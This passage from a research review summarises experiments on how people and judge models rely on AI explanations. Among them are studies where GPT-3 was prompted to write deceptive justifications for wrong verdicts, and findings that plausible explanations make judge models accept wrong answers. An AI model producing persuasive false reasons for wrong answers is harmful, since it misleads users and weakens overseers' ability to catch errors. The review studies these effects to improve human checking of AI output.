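In this experiment, an explanation counted as "correct" if it fitted the species the AI had named, even if the AI had named the wrong one. When the AI was wrong, a "correct" explanation therefore gave consistent reasons for the wrong answer, and an "incorrect" one gave reasons that didn't fit that answer.

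Participants tended to doubt the AI's answer when its explanation did not fit, which made them less likely to adopt correct advice but more likely to keep their own correct answer when the advice was wrong. Experts who had been right before receiving wrong advice kept their answer 57% of the time when the photographs did not match the species the AI named, and 29% of the time when they did. With written descriptions, however, experts kept their answer 9 percentage points less often when the description did not match.

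Non-experts adopted correct advice 26 points more often with matching photographs than with mismatched ones. With written descriptions, the correctness of the explanation changed the adoption rate by only 3 points.

This fits how easily readers can spot an error in each format. Almost anyone can see a problem when three photographs show three different birds, but only someone who knows the species would notice that a description wrongly gives it a grey head. The photographs could even point to the right answer. In one case, the AI labelled a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers. Spitzer and colleagues counted this as an incorrect explanation because it didn't fit the AI's answer, but it may have accurately reflected what the system had picked up in the image. If so, it is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing a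 faithful explanation of a wrong output.

Non-experts were right about 49% of the time when the explanation was correct, whether it was a description or a photograph. Their accuracy fell to 43% with false descriptions and to 37% with mismatched photographs. Across all participants, though, the explanation's correctness had no statistically significant effect on final accuracy. When an AI is wrong half the time, doubting its answers prevents some errors and causes others. With a more accurate AI, mismatched photographs would mostly make people reject right answers.

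The experts finished with about 56% accuracy, compared with about 47% on their own and 50% for the AI. The non-experts had identified only about 7% of the birds on their own, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a false explanation can persuade novices to abandon a right answer. The researchers also tested 18 hypotheses and accepted results at a looser standard than usual, so the smaller findings need repeating, including the finding that false descriptions harmed people who prefer verbal information the most.

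### False reasons for wrong answers

A false reason does the most damage when it supports a wrong answer. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this on news headlines. Its 589 American participants each rated 20 headlines on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict on each headline and could revise their rating. One group saw only the verdict, and the other also saw a reason. The AI gave the true verdict in some cases and the opposite in others.

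GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the reasons by completing the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because". The researchers chose each verdict, and GPT-3 generated a justification for it without classifying the headline itself. The deceptive condition therefore paired a wrong verdict with an unfaithful explanation.

Danry and colleagues estimate that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. In both cases, about 70% of the combined shift came from the verdict. The results for clinicians and people screening proposals were similar, with the recommendation alone accounting for most of the change.

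The paper's best-known finding is that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. But the study measured the size of the change in either direction, which may have favoured deception. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. If participants' first ratings leaned towards the truth, deceptive explanations could change them more, even if they were no better written.

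Faulty logic weakened some of the deceptive explanations. Danry and colleagues compared logically valid reasons, which would prove the verdict if they were true, with invalid ones, which would not. Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive reason was invalid, but invalid logic made no significant difference for true headlines. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. The researchers suggest overconfidence as a cause, but they did not measure what these people knew.

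Medical students also did worse with misleading explanations. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice students to work without a language model, with reliable help from one, or with help that sounded authoritative but was flawed. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients in the style of the US medical licensing examination, according to the commentary *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*.

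Teng and colleagues found that misleading explanations significantly lowered students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly raise it. With misleading explanations, the students' confidence did not reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones, so they could not have used it to decide which diagnoses to check again.

Teng and colleagues conclude that the harm from false explanations is greater than the benefit from correct ones. The harm is well supported, but the claim that it exceeds the benefit is weaker. With 111 students in three groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and a significant loss alongside a non-significant gain does not prove that the two differ in size. The comparison group also received no help, so the loss includes the effect of any wrong diagnosis that the flawed help pointed to. Isolating the effect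 of the explanations would have required a group that received wrong answers without explanations.

### Do readers notice a faulty step?

These experiments all measured what people decided or believed. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) instead asked readers directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short moral scenario, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers started with sound reasoning and planted one kind of error in some of it by removing a necessary step (an omission), adding an inconsistency (a contradiction), or inventing a detail that was not in the picture or the text (a fabrication).

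| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Fabrication | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About two thirds of readers reported an error when the reasoning contained a contradiction or a fabrication, but only 39% did when a step was missing. Some readers also reported errors in sound reasoning. The discriminability measure d', which accounts for these false alarms, was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for fabrications and 0.75 for omissions. Ordinary readers may detect errors less well than these participants did, because participants knew from the question that there might be an error to find.

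Readers who reported an error in flawed reasoning gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning. Park and colleagues note that this does not show that agreeing with a verdict makes people read less carefully. Someone who already disagreed may have looked harder for a mistake, or reported one without finding the planted error. Half the verdicts were also wrong according to the moral dataset that supplied the scenarios, so the averages combine ratings of false reasons for right verdicts with ratings of false reasons for wrong ones.

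Confident wording also made readers less likely to report an error. When Park and colleagues added phrases such as "without doubt" to the reasoning, 40.5% reported one, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. These figures seem to include responses to sound reasoning, since the rate for the three kinds of flawed reasoning alone would be nearer 58%. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report errors, real or imagined, rather than worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound.

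Using another AI to do the check would help only partly. Six models performed the same task, and they also had the most trouble with omissions, finding between 30% and 68% of them. Prompting specifically for missing steps raised detection to 90%, but it also led the checking model to report errors in half of the sound reasoning.

### Can deliberately false text stand in for honest mistakes?

In most of these experiments, researchers created the false explanations deliberately. They told GPT-4o to write a reason that did not fit, made GPT-3 defend a false headline, or edited a sound argument. In ordinary use, a chatbot that makes a mistake usually writes a reason for it without being told to mislead. Readers see only the text in either case, so the difference matters only if deliberate falsehoods read differently from those a system produces by itself, or concern different questions.

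False explanations in experiments probably read differently from those a chatbot gives its users, because researchers pick the good ones. Danry and colleagues generated five deceptive explanations for each headline, ranked them by how closely they matched the headline and how little they repeated themselves, and kept the best. They selected the honest explanations the same way, which makes the comparison between the two fairer. But a person using a chatbot reads the first explanation it writes, including any contradictions like those that made some of ChatGPT's explanations less persuasive in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

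Other differences could make the experiments understate the problem. GPT-3 wrote less fluently than current models do. Participants may also grow suspicious when they see false explanations far more often than users of a good system would.

The bird experiment is the best guide to unprompted errors, because the system itself produced the misidentifications and the false descriptions. The researchers drew their cases from 1,864 photographs, of which the AI had misidentified 255. The false descriptions changed people's decisions only a little, though they were short lists of features and contained no argument.

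HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes the Nature Medicine experiment on skin disease, in which fluent explanations from a language model raised people's confidence even when the diagnostic model was wrong. People often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did, and performed best when they saw the prediction without any explanation. So explanations can make people more confident in a mistake even when nobody meant to deceive them. This supports the direction of Danry and colleagues' main result but not its size, and it gives no reason to think that a system's unintended errors persuade people more than its correct explanations do.

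People catch some kinds of error more easily than others. Park and colleagues also examined reasoning from six models without planted errors, and omissions were the most common fault. Another model judged the reasoning, however, and some of the missing steps may have been too obvious to need stating. Still, experiments that plant contradictions and invented facts test people on the errors they catch most easily, rather than on the omissions that are more common in models' own reasoning.

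## When does an explanation help a person catch an error?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people accept wrong advice that comes with a plausible explanation. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. They may be able to check the explanation but decide that it isn't worth the effort. Or the explanation may contain nothing that would let them check the answer. All of these may be partly true, but they call for different remedies. For instance, making an explanation quicker to check will not help people who ignore its content.

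### Does an empty reason persuade people?

People are more likely to grant a request that comes with a justification, even one that conveys no information, such as asking to go first in a queue "because I need to go first". In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether such empty, or placebic, explanations also increase trust in computer systems. Thirty people tried a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations with a real explanation, a placebic one or none. They concluded that placebic explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. But a study of 30 people in three groups could easily miss a difference between real and placebic explanations, and it measured trust, which predicts reliance only loosely.

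Other studies suggest that an explanation's content does matter. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier whose explanations varied in how much sense they made to humans. Participants underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations were weak, which counts against the idea that any explanation at all makes a system seem competent.

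In the architecture experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, participants accepted the AI's answers about as often with a reason that described the wrong style as with no reason, so a fluent reason did not persuade them by itself. But these participants had time to read, which people may not have in an emergency. Researchers have also tried uninformative messages from an evacuation robot in that setting.

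### Is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a strategic choice. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked, which takes no effort but sometimes leads to a mistake. On this view, people should check more often when checking takes little effort compared with doing the task, and when being right is worth more to them. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much work as the task, as in reading comprehension.

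Five experiments tested this with 731 online participants, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. The usual explanation highlighted a path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this path visibly went through a wall. Participants got feedback on their answers during practice but not during the test.

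The table shows the main results for overreliance. The estimates are in the units of a statistical model, not percentage points, and a higher number means a larger reduction in overreliance. If an interval includes zero, the data do not clearly show a reduction.

| Comparison | Mazes | Estimated reduction in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
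| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The first experiment had 340 participants and varied the difficulty of the mazes, which were grids of 10 by 10 cells (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). Without explanations, people overrelied on the AI more in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes, where it also made people's final answers more accurate.

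The result for easy mazes provides little evidence either way. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept only easy mazes that all six of their testers solved unaided, so participants probably accepted too few wrong answers for an explanation to make a difference. The estimates for medium and hard mazes point in the same direction, and their intervals overlap. The experiment therefore shows that the path helped with hard mazes, but not how hard a task must be before such an explanation becomes useful.

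The second experiment varied how much effort checking took. Another 170 people received the AI's path as a list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than the people in the first experiment who had seen the path highlighted, even though both formats described the same kind of path. In a further analysis, written directions made no difference compared with no explanation at any level of difficulty. These results support the idea that effort matters and are further evidence against the idea that giving any reason increases reliance. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the second group separately, so people were not randomly assigned to a format.

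A small exploratory study then tested ways to make the AI's mistakes impossible to miss. In it, 16 people saw a path that stopped where it hit a wall, and 15 saw one that turned blue after the wall. Nobody in the blue-path group accepted a wrong answer, though each person saw only about three. A real system could display such a warning only if it could detect that its path was illegal, and then it could also withhold the answer. The result shows that people reject an answer once they know it is wrong, but it does not solve the problem of showing them that it is wrong.

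In the fourth experiment, 114 participants worked on hard mazes, earning one cent for each right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate, and the highlighted path again reduced overreliance. Experiments that pay a flat fee may therefore overestimate how often people would accept wrong advice when mistakes have consequences for them. But Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test high-stakes work such as medicine, and they warn that people may weigh consequences differently there.

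In the last experiment, 76 people repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The price of the explanation changed after each of five choices, which showed roughly how much pay a person would give up for it. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. These sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents, but people valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work.

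The effort of checking explains well why people leave an explanation unchecked, but not why an unchecked explanation would make them more likely to accept a wrong answer than no explanation would. If people merely skipped the explanation, it should make no difference, as with the written directions. But in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Danry and colleagues, prose reasons did increase agreement with wrong answers or belief in false verdicts. Those reasons argued for the answer, while the written directions only listed turns, so readers may find an argument convincing even when they do not check it.

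### What if the explanation offers nothing to check?

Some explanations would not help even a reader willing to spend an hour on them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. It compares this with a class of computer science problems whose solutions may take a very long time to find but are quick to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may require an enormous search, but anyone can check one by looking at each connection once. Similarly, a person can check a proposed path through a maze by following it, without exploring the rest.

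An explanation that exposes the AI's errors could make a team more accurate than either of its members. Suppose that people in the maze experiments spot every illegal path and then solve those mazes as accurately as the pilot participants did alone (83.5%). The AI gets 80% of the mazes right, and people correct 83.5% of the remaining 20%, so the team gets about 97% right. An AI can therefore be useful even to people who are slightly more accurate than it is, though real teams would do worse than this if the AI made its mistakes on mazes that people also found hard.

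A quick check may work for only one kind of answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and shows a path, a person can confirm the answer by checking that the path is legal. If the path is illegal, the maze may still have another way out. An AI that wrongly says there is no way out has no path to show, so the person would have to search the maze for one to refute it.

Most explanations in the research do not allow even a one-sided check. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but not who wrote the review or why, which determines whether it is fake. Fok and Weld suggest that people feel confirmed when the highlights match their intuitions and often explain away any mismatch. A passage quoted from a trusted source is a rare case where highlighted text is enough to verify the AI's answer to a factual question, because the reader can see whether the passage contains that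 answer.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tests from earlier studies by whether the explanation let a person verify the AI's answer. In all five tests where it did, the human-AI team was more accurate than the person or the AI alone. None of the other 24 gave good evidence that explanations produced such a gain. In three of them the team beat both members, but it also did so when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The evidence is weaker because Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already available. Two of the five successes also used interactive explanations, so something other than verification may have helped.

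They also conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to whether an explanation improves a decision. A path through a maze proves that an exit is right even if a separate program drew the path after the AI had guessed the exit. But they acknowledge that a faithful explanation can occasionally reveal that the AI used an obviously bad reason, as with the hotel review that a program labelled fake because of its exclamation marks. Their argument also covers only single decisions. A person who wants to find faults in a system, or predict how it will behave in other cases, has more reason to care whether the explanation is faithful.

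### Measuring whether an explanation reveals errors

Zhu and colleagues turned this idea into a measure, which they call error verifiability. A rater first judges whether an answer is right without seeing an explanation, and a rater then judges it with one. Let G be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let c₀ be 1 if the verdict without the explanation is correct, and let c₁ be 1 if the verdict with it is correct. The measure averages the share of correct verdicts with the explanation over the four combinations of G and c₀:

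v(g, k) = E[c₁ | G = g, c₀ = k]

v_bal = ¼ [v(0,0) + v(0,1) + v(1,0) + v(1,1)]

Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right.

| Answer | Verdict without the explanation | Number of answers | Correct verdicts with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 60 | 18 (30%) |
| Wrong | Rejected | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| Right | Rejected | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Right | Accepted | 800 | 760 (95%) |

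The rater judges 886 of the 1,000 answers correctly, slightly fewer than the 900 that someone would judge correctly by accepting everything. But the rater catches 46 of the 100 errors. The rater's v_bal is (0.30 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.95)/4, or 0.69, compared with 0.5 for accepting everything.

Zhu and colleagues applied v_bal to language models answering mathematical and factual questions, and found that explanations did not become more useful as the models became more accurate. Further training raised one small model's accuracy on school arithmetic by up to 56 percentage points, but v_bal changed little. Raters also caught fewer of that model's convincing errors after it was trained towards preferred answers. Of the wrong answers that had fooled them without an explanation, they rejected 71.7% with one before this training stage and 60.2% after it. Across seven models, the most accurate tended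 to have the lowest v_bal scores.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes wrong explanations more fluent and so removes clues to the error. The questions that a better model still gets wrong may also be harder, which would make its errors difficult to spot even if the explanations were no more fluent. Grouping answers by the rater's first verdict only partly solves this problem.

Rewriting the explanations in a simpler or more structured style did not reliably help, and on school arithmetic it made the explanations worse. Making an explanation easier to read may therefore not make its errors easier to find. Two methods that added outside information did help. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the explanation to point out disagreements, which raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model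 checked each claim separately and marked the doubtful ones in the text, which raised it by 0.03 to 0.09.

The raters in these tests were language models. In a study with 19 students and 40 competition math problems, the students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models agreed moderately well with the students when both saw explanations. This supports using the models as substitutes for people on math problems, but it is weak evidence for using them on factual questions.

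### What if the evidence is on the same screen?

A reader can check a factual explanation against the documents behind it, if they open them. Most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked on a source. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the documents one click away in the same window. Their 208 online participants assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they were given an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two evidence documents. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict that quoted the documents, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

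The table shows how often they used the verdict, with the discriminability measure d' calculated from the group averages.

| Explanation | Used right advice | Used wrong advice | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

Warren and colleagues found that participants in every group could tell right advice from wrong fairly well, with no significant difference in reliance between the groups. But use of wrong advice rose 4 points with explanations of the verdict, about as much as the 4.6 points Kim and colleagues observed without sources. Warren and colleagues' experiment was too small to rule out an effect of that size. Every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents protected people.

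About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, as 83% of participants without explanations opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those with them. A person who reads only the explanation misses any passage it doesn't quote.

Warren and colleagues warn that explanations could mislead people by selecting evidence or taking it out of context. One claim in their study, that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build, came from a meme that had cut short a quotation about badly placed windmills. The full quotation added that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy within three years. A reader with the full document can find the missing part, but one who sees only the shortened quotation has no reason to look for it. According to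 the researchers, participants were fairly alert to such mismatches, but longer or more complex documents would make them harder to catch. The researchers had also told participants to consider all the evidence reasonably reliable, which people cannot assume about a web page.

### Can a second model check the explanation?

If people lack the time or knowledge to check an answer, another model might check it for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can read both images and text. Each model saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Ordinary explanations made the models reject fewer wrong answers (29.7% instead of 42.4%) and fewer right ones (12.6% instead of 23.3%). On average, the criterion c, which measures bias towards accepting or rejecting,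 moved by −0.39 towards acceptance. There was no clear change in d', which measures how well the models tell right answers from wrong ones. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as ordinary explanations.

Empty text instead made the models slightly less likely to accept an answer, and explanations taken from a different question made them much less likely to. Like the people in the architecture experiment, these models responded to whether the reason supported the answer. Two of the 14 models were exceptions. One hardly reacted to the explanations, and the other became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

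A second model that reads the first model's explanation may make the same mistake as the person, for the same reason. Its approval would add little independent evidence and could make the person more confident. Even on easy questions that the models answered correctly 93% of the time by themselves, persuasive explanations reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

A safer check would have the second model answer the question independently before it receives the explanation. Cai and colleagues found that telling a model to answer before judging improved its rejection of wrong answers on average, although the explanation was still present and the results varied between models. The second model could then check individual claims against outside sources, as in the fact-checking method of Zhu and colleagues. Hiding the explanation would not be enough on its own, because the models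 accepted more than half of the wrong answers even without one.

### The conditions for catching an error

An explanation can expose an error only if the error creates a flaw in the explanation. In a maze, for example, no legal path leads to a wrong exit, so an explanation that traces a path to one must cross a wall. But an explanation can also give a true reason for a wrong answer. An AI might label a genuine hotel review fake because it never describes the room, and the review may indeed not describe it.

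The reader also needs something to check the explanation against, such as the maze, a source document or their own knowledge. Omitted steps and selective quotations are hard to catch because every sentence the reader sees may be true.

Finally, checking has to take much less effort than doing the task, and a mistake has to matter enough to justify checking. The maze experiments support both conditions, though only for puzzles and small sums of money. People may still not check when both conditions are met. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people accepted wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, even though comparing the two population figures in the Brazil example would have taken seconds.

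## Does making people think first reduce overreliance?

People often don't check an explanation, even when checking would take seconds. One remedy is an interface that makes them think about the problem before or while they see the advice. Researchers call this cognitive forcing.

The idea comes from medicine. Doctors who make a wrong diagnosis often have the knowledge they need but put the information together badly. Medical schools can warn them about this in advance, whereas a forcing step interrupts them during the diagnosis, for example with a checklist, a diagnostic time-out (a planned pause to reconsider), or a rule that the doctor must exclude an alternative first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite medical studies in which such steps improved diagnoses more than training did, and they applied the idea to AI advice. They start from the theory that people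 make most decisions by quick rules of thumb and only occasionally reason carefully, because it takes effort. If so, users of an AI system will form a general view of how good it is and follow or ignore its advice accordingly, instead of weighing each explanation.

### The meal experiment

Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient that had a similar flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten, so someone guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

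A simulated AI suggested ingredient replacements and was right for 75% of the meals. For the others, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

In the two plain designs, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation, which gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of four possible replacements. One of these designs also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Buçinca and colleagues compared them with three forcing designs that used the same explanation:

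- *Decide first:* participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- *Wait:* a message that the AI was processing the image stayed on the screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- *Ask:* participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The researchers recruited 260 American adults online and analysed the results of 199. Most of those they excluded had repeatedly chosen to replace an ingredient that was not on the plate. Each participant answered 26 questions in two blocks, with a different design in each block.

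| Share of answers | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both ingredients right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, participants with a forcing design found the right ingredient more than three times as often as those with plain explanations. They still did much worse than people who had no AI, and about half the time they removed the ingredient the AI had wrongly suggested. Accuracy over all meals did not improve.

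Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so their experiment does not show whether having people decide first, the usual procedure in experiments on appropriate reliance, works better than a 30-second wait.

### Who benefits, and who objects?

The evidence is mixed on whether people dislike the designs that work best, though Buçinca and colleagues expected this trade-off and conclude that it exists. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these two differences was significant.

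The claim rests mainly on the finding that participants who gave higher ratings for trust and preference did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation would also appear if some people trust AI more than others and follow it more often, whatever the design.

The other drawback concerns who benefits. Psychologists call how much a person enjoys effortful thinking their "need for cognition". Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split the participants into higher- and lower-scoring halves. Each cell below gives the result with plain explanations, then with forcing designs.

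| Measure | Enjoy effortful thinking more | Enjoy it less |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Got both ingredients right when the AI was wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Would use the system often (1–5) | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy thinking hard. On the stricter measure, getting both ingredients right, only the half of participants who enjoyed it more improved significantly. But the AI's mistake was in the ingredient to remove, and on that choice the other half gained almost as much (17 percentage points versus 21). The researchers tested each half separately but did not test whether their gains differed, so an unequal benefit is possible but not established.

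In their ratings, people who enjoy effortful thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less, while the others did not mind them. If users can switch a forcing step off, those who gain most from it may be the first to do so.

### Do people merely reject more?

A step that forces people to think first could reduce overreliance without improving their judgement. If advice becomes tiresome to get or use, people will rely on it less, whether it is right or wrong.

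To show that thinking first improves people's judgement rather than just making them reluctant to accept advice, a study must report how often they accept both right and wrong advice. Reluctance alone lowers both rates and changes only the criterion c, while better judgement raises discriminability d'. It also helps to know what people answered instead, because someone who rejects wrong advice can still answer incorrectly.

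Buçinca and colleagues report people's accuracy on all meals and on the quarter where the AI was wrong, from which we can calculate their accuracy when the AI was right. With plain explanations, 56% = 0.75 × x + 0.25 × 8%, which makes x about 72%. The same calculation for forcing designs gives about 67%. Forcing therefore reduced acceptance of right advice by about 5 points and of wrong advice by 16 (from 64% to 48%). In signal-detection terms, people became more reluctant to accept advice (c moved from about −0.5 to −0.2), but they also seem to have become better at telling when the AI was wrong (d' rose from about 0.2 to 0.5).

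Participants' other mistakes support this. When the AI was wrong, participants removed an ingredient that was neither the right one nor the AI's choice on 27% of meals with plain explanations and 26% with forcing designs. So nearly all the wrong suggestions they stopped following were replaced by right answers. People without AI chose the wrong ingredient on about half of these meals, so if participants had rejected suggestions at random and then solved the problem alone, they would probably have made more mistakes of their own.

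The same arithmetic explains why overall accuracy stayed flat. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the meals where the AI was wrong but lowered it by about 5 points on the meals where the AI was right, and there were three times as many of those. If these rates held for a better AI, forcing would start to reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. This threshold is rough because it comes from rounded averages. A forcing step on every piece of advice therefore suits systems that are often wrong, or tasks where accepting an error does far more harm than rejecting a right answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest steps only on the few cases where they are likely to change the outcome.

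### Disclaimers and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both acceptance rates directly for advice from a language model. Their 400 American participants each answered two difficult questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. The model's advice on the law-school questions was right half the time. One group saw ordinary advice, and three groups saw changed versions:

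- *Disclaimer:* a sentence after the advice told participants to verify it.
- *Highlighting:* colour marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- *Withheld answer:* the model argued for its answer without naming it, or set out the calculation for the jar without the last step.

Bo and colleagues counted only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. The table gives their acceptance rates and the d' and c calculated from them. For the jars, any move towards the advice counts as acceptance, and advice counts as right if following it would have improved the estimate.

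| Task and version | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Law school, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Law school, highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Law school, withheld answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Jars, ordinary advice | 91% | 85% | 0.30 | −1.19 |
| Jars, withheld answer | 67% | 57% | 0.26 | −0.31 |

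The jar task shows the objection most clearly. Withholding the final number cut acceptance of wrong advice by 28 points and of right advice by 24, and d', which measures how well participants told the two apart, did not improve. Participants had to finish the calculation themselves to learn what the model recommended, and many apparently did not bother. Those who did spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the number, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

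On the law-school questions, withholding the answer and highlighting doubtful words both significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Acceptance of right advice fell too, by 8 and 14 points, although these drops could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues conclude that the interventions reduce overreliance but generally fail to improve appropriate reliance.

The exception was the plain disclaimer, the only version that significantly improved the combined score, which is the acceptance rate for right advice divided by the rate for wrong advice. This score can rise merely because people become stricter. For example, with d' fixed at 0.26, moving c from −0.28 to 0.13 would raise it from about 1.18 to 1.26. Strictness doesn't explain the disclaimer's result, because c hardly moved and people accepted more of the right advice. But the result could easily be luck. It is based on only two questions,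 its p-value was 0.04 among a dozen comparisons of this score across both tasks, and it did not recur in the jar task.

All participants, including those given ordinary advice, answered alone before seeing the model's advice, which Bo and colleagues acknowledge is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of a further step on people who have already thought about the question, and it may understate the effect of a disclaimer or a withheld answer on someone who asks a chatbot straight away. The experiment gives little support to general recommendations such as those in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), which lists extra clicks and disclaimers among the ways to reduce reliance. Reducing reliance is easy, but it helps only if people still follow correct advice.

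Participants' confidence was also not a reliable sign that they had decided correctly. On the law-school questions, it rose more after they wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected advice than after they decided correctly.

### Questions about a plan

Many AI systems now show a plan of the steps they propose to take, before or alongside the finished work. A user who reads the plan can in principle notice that the system has misunderstood the request. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people notice such misunderstandings.

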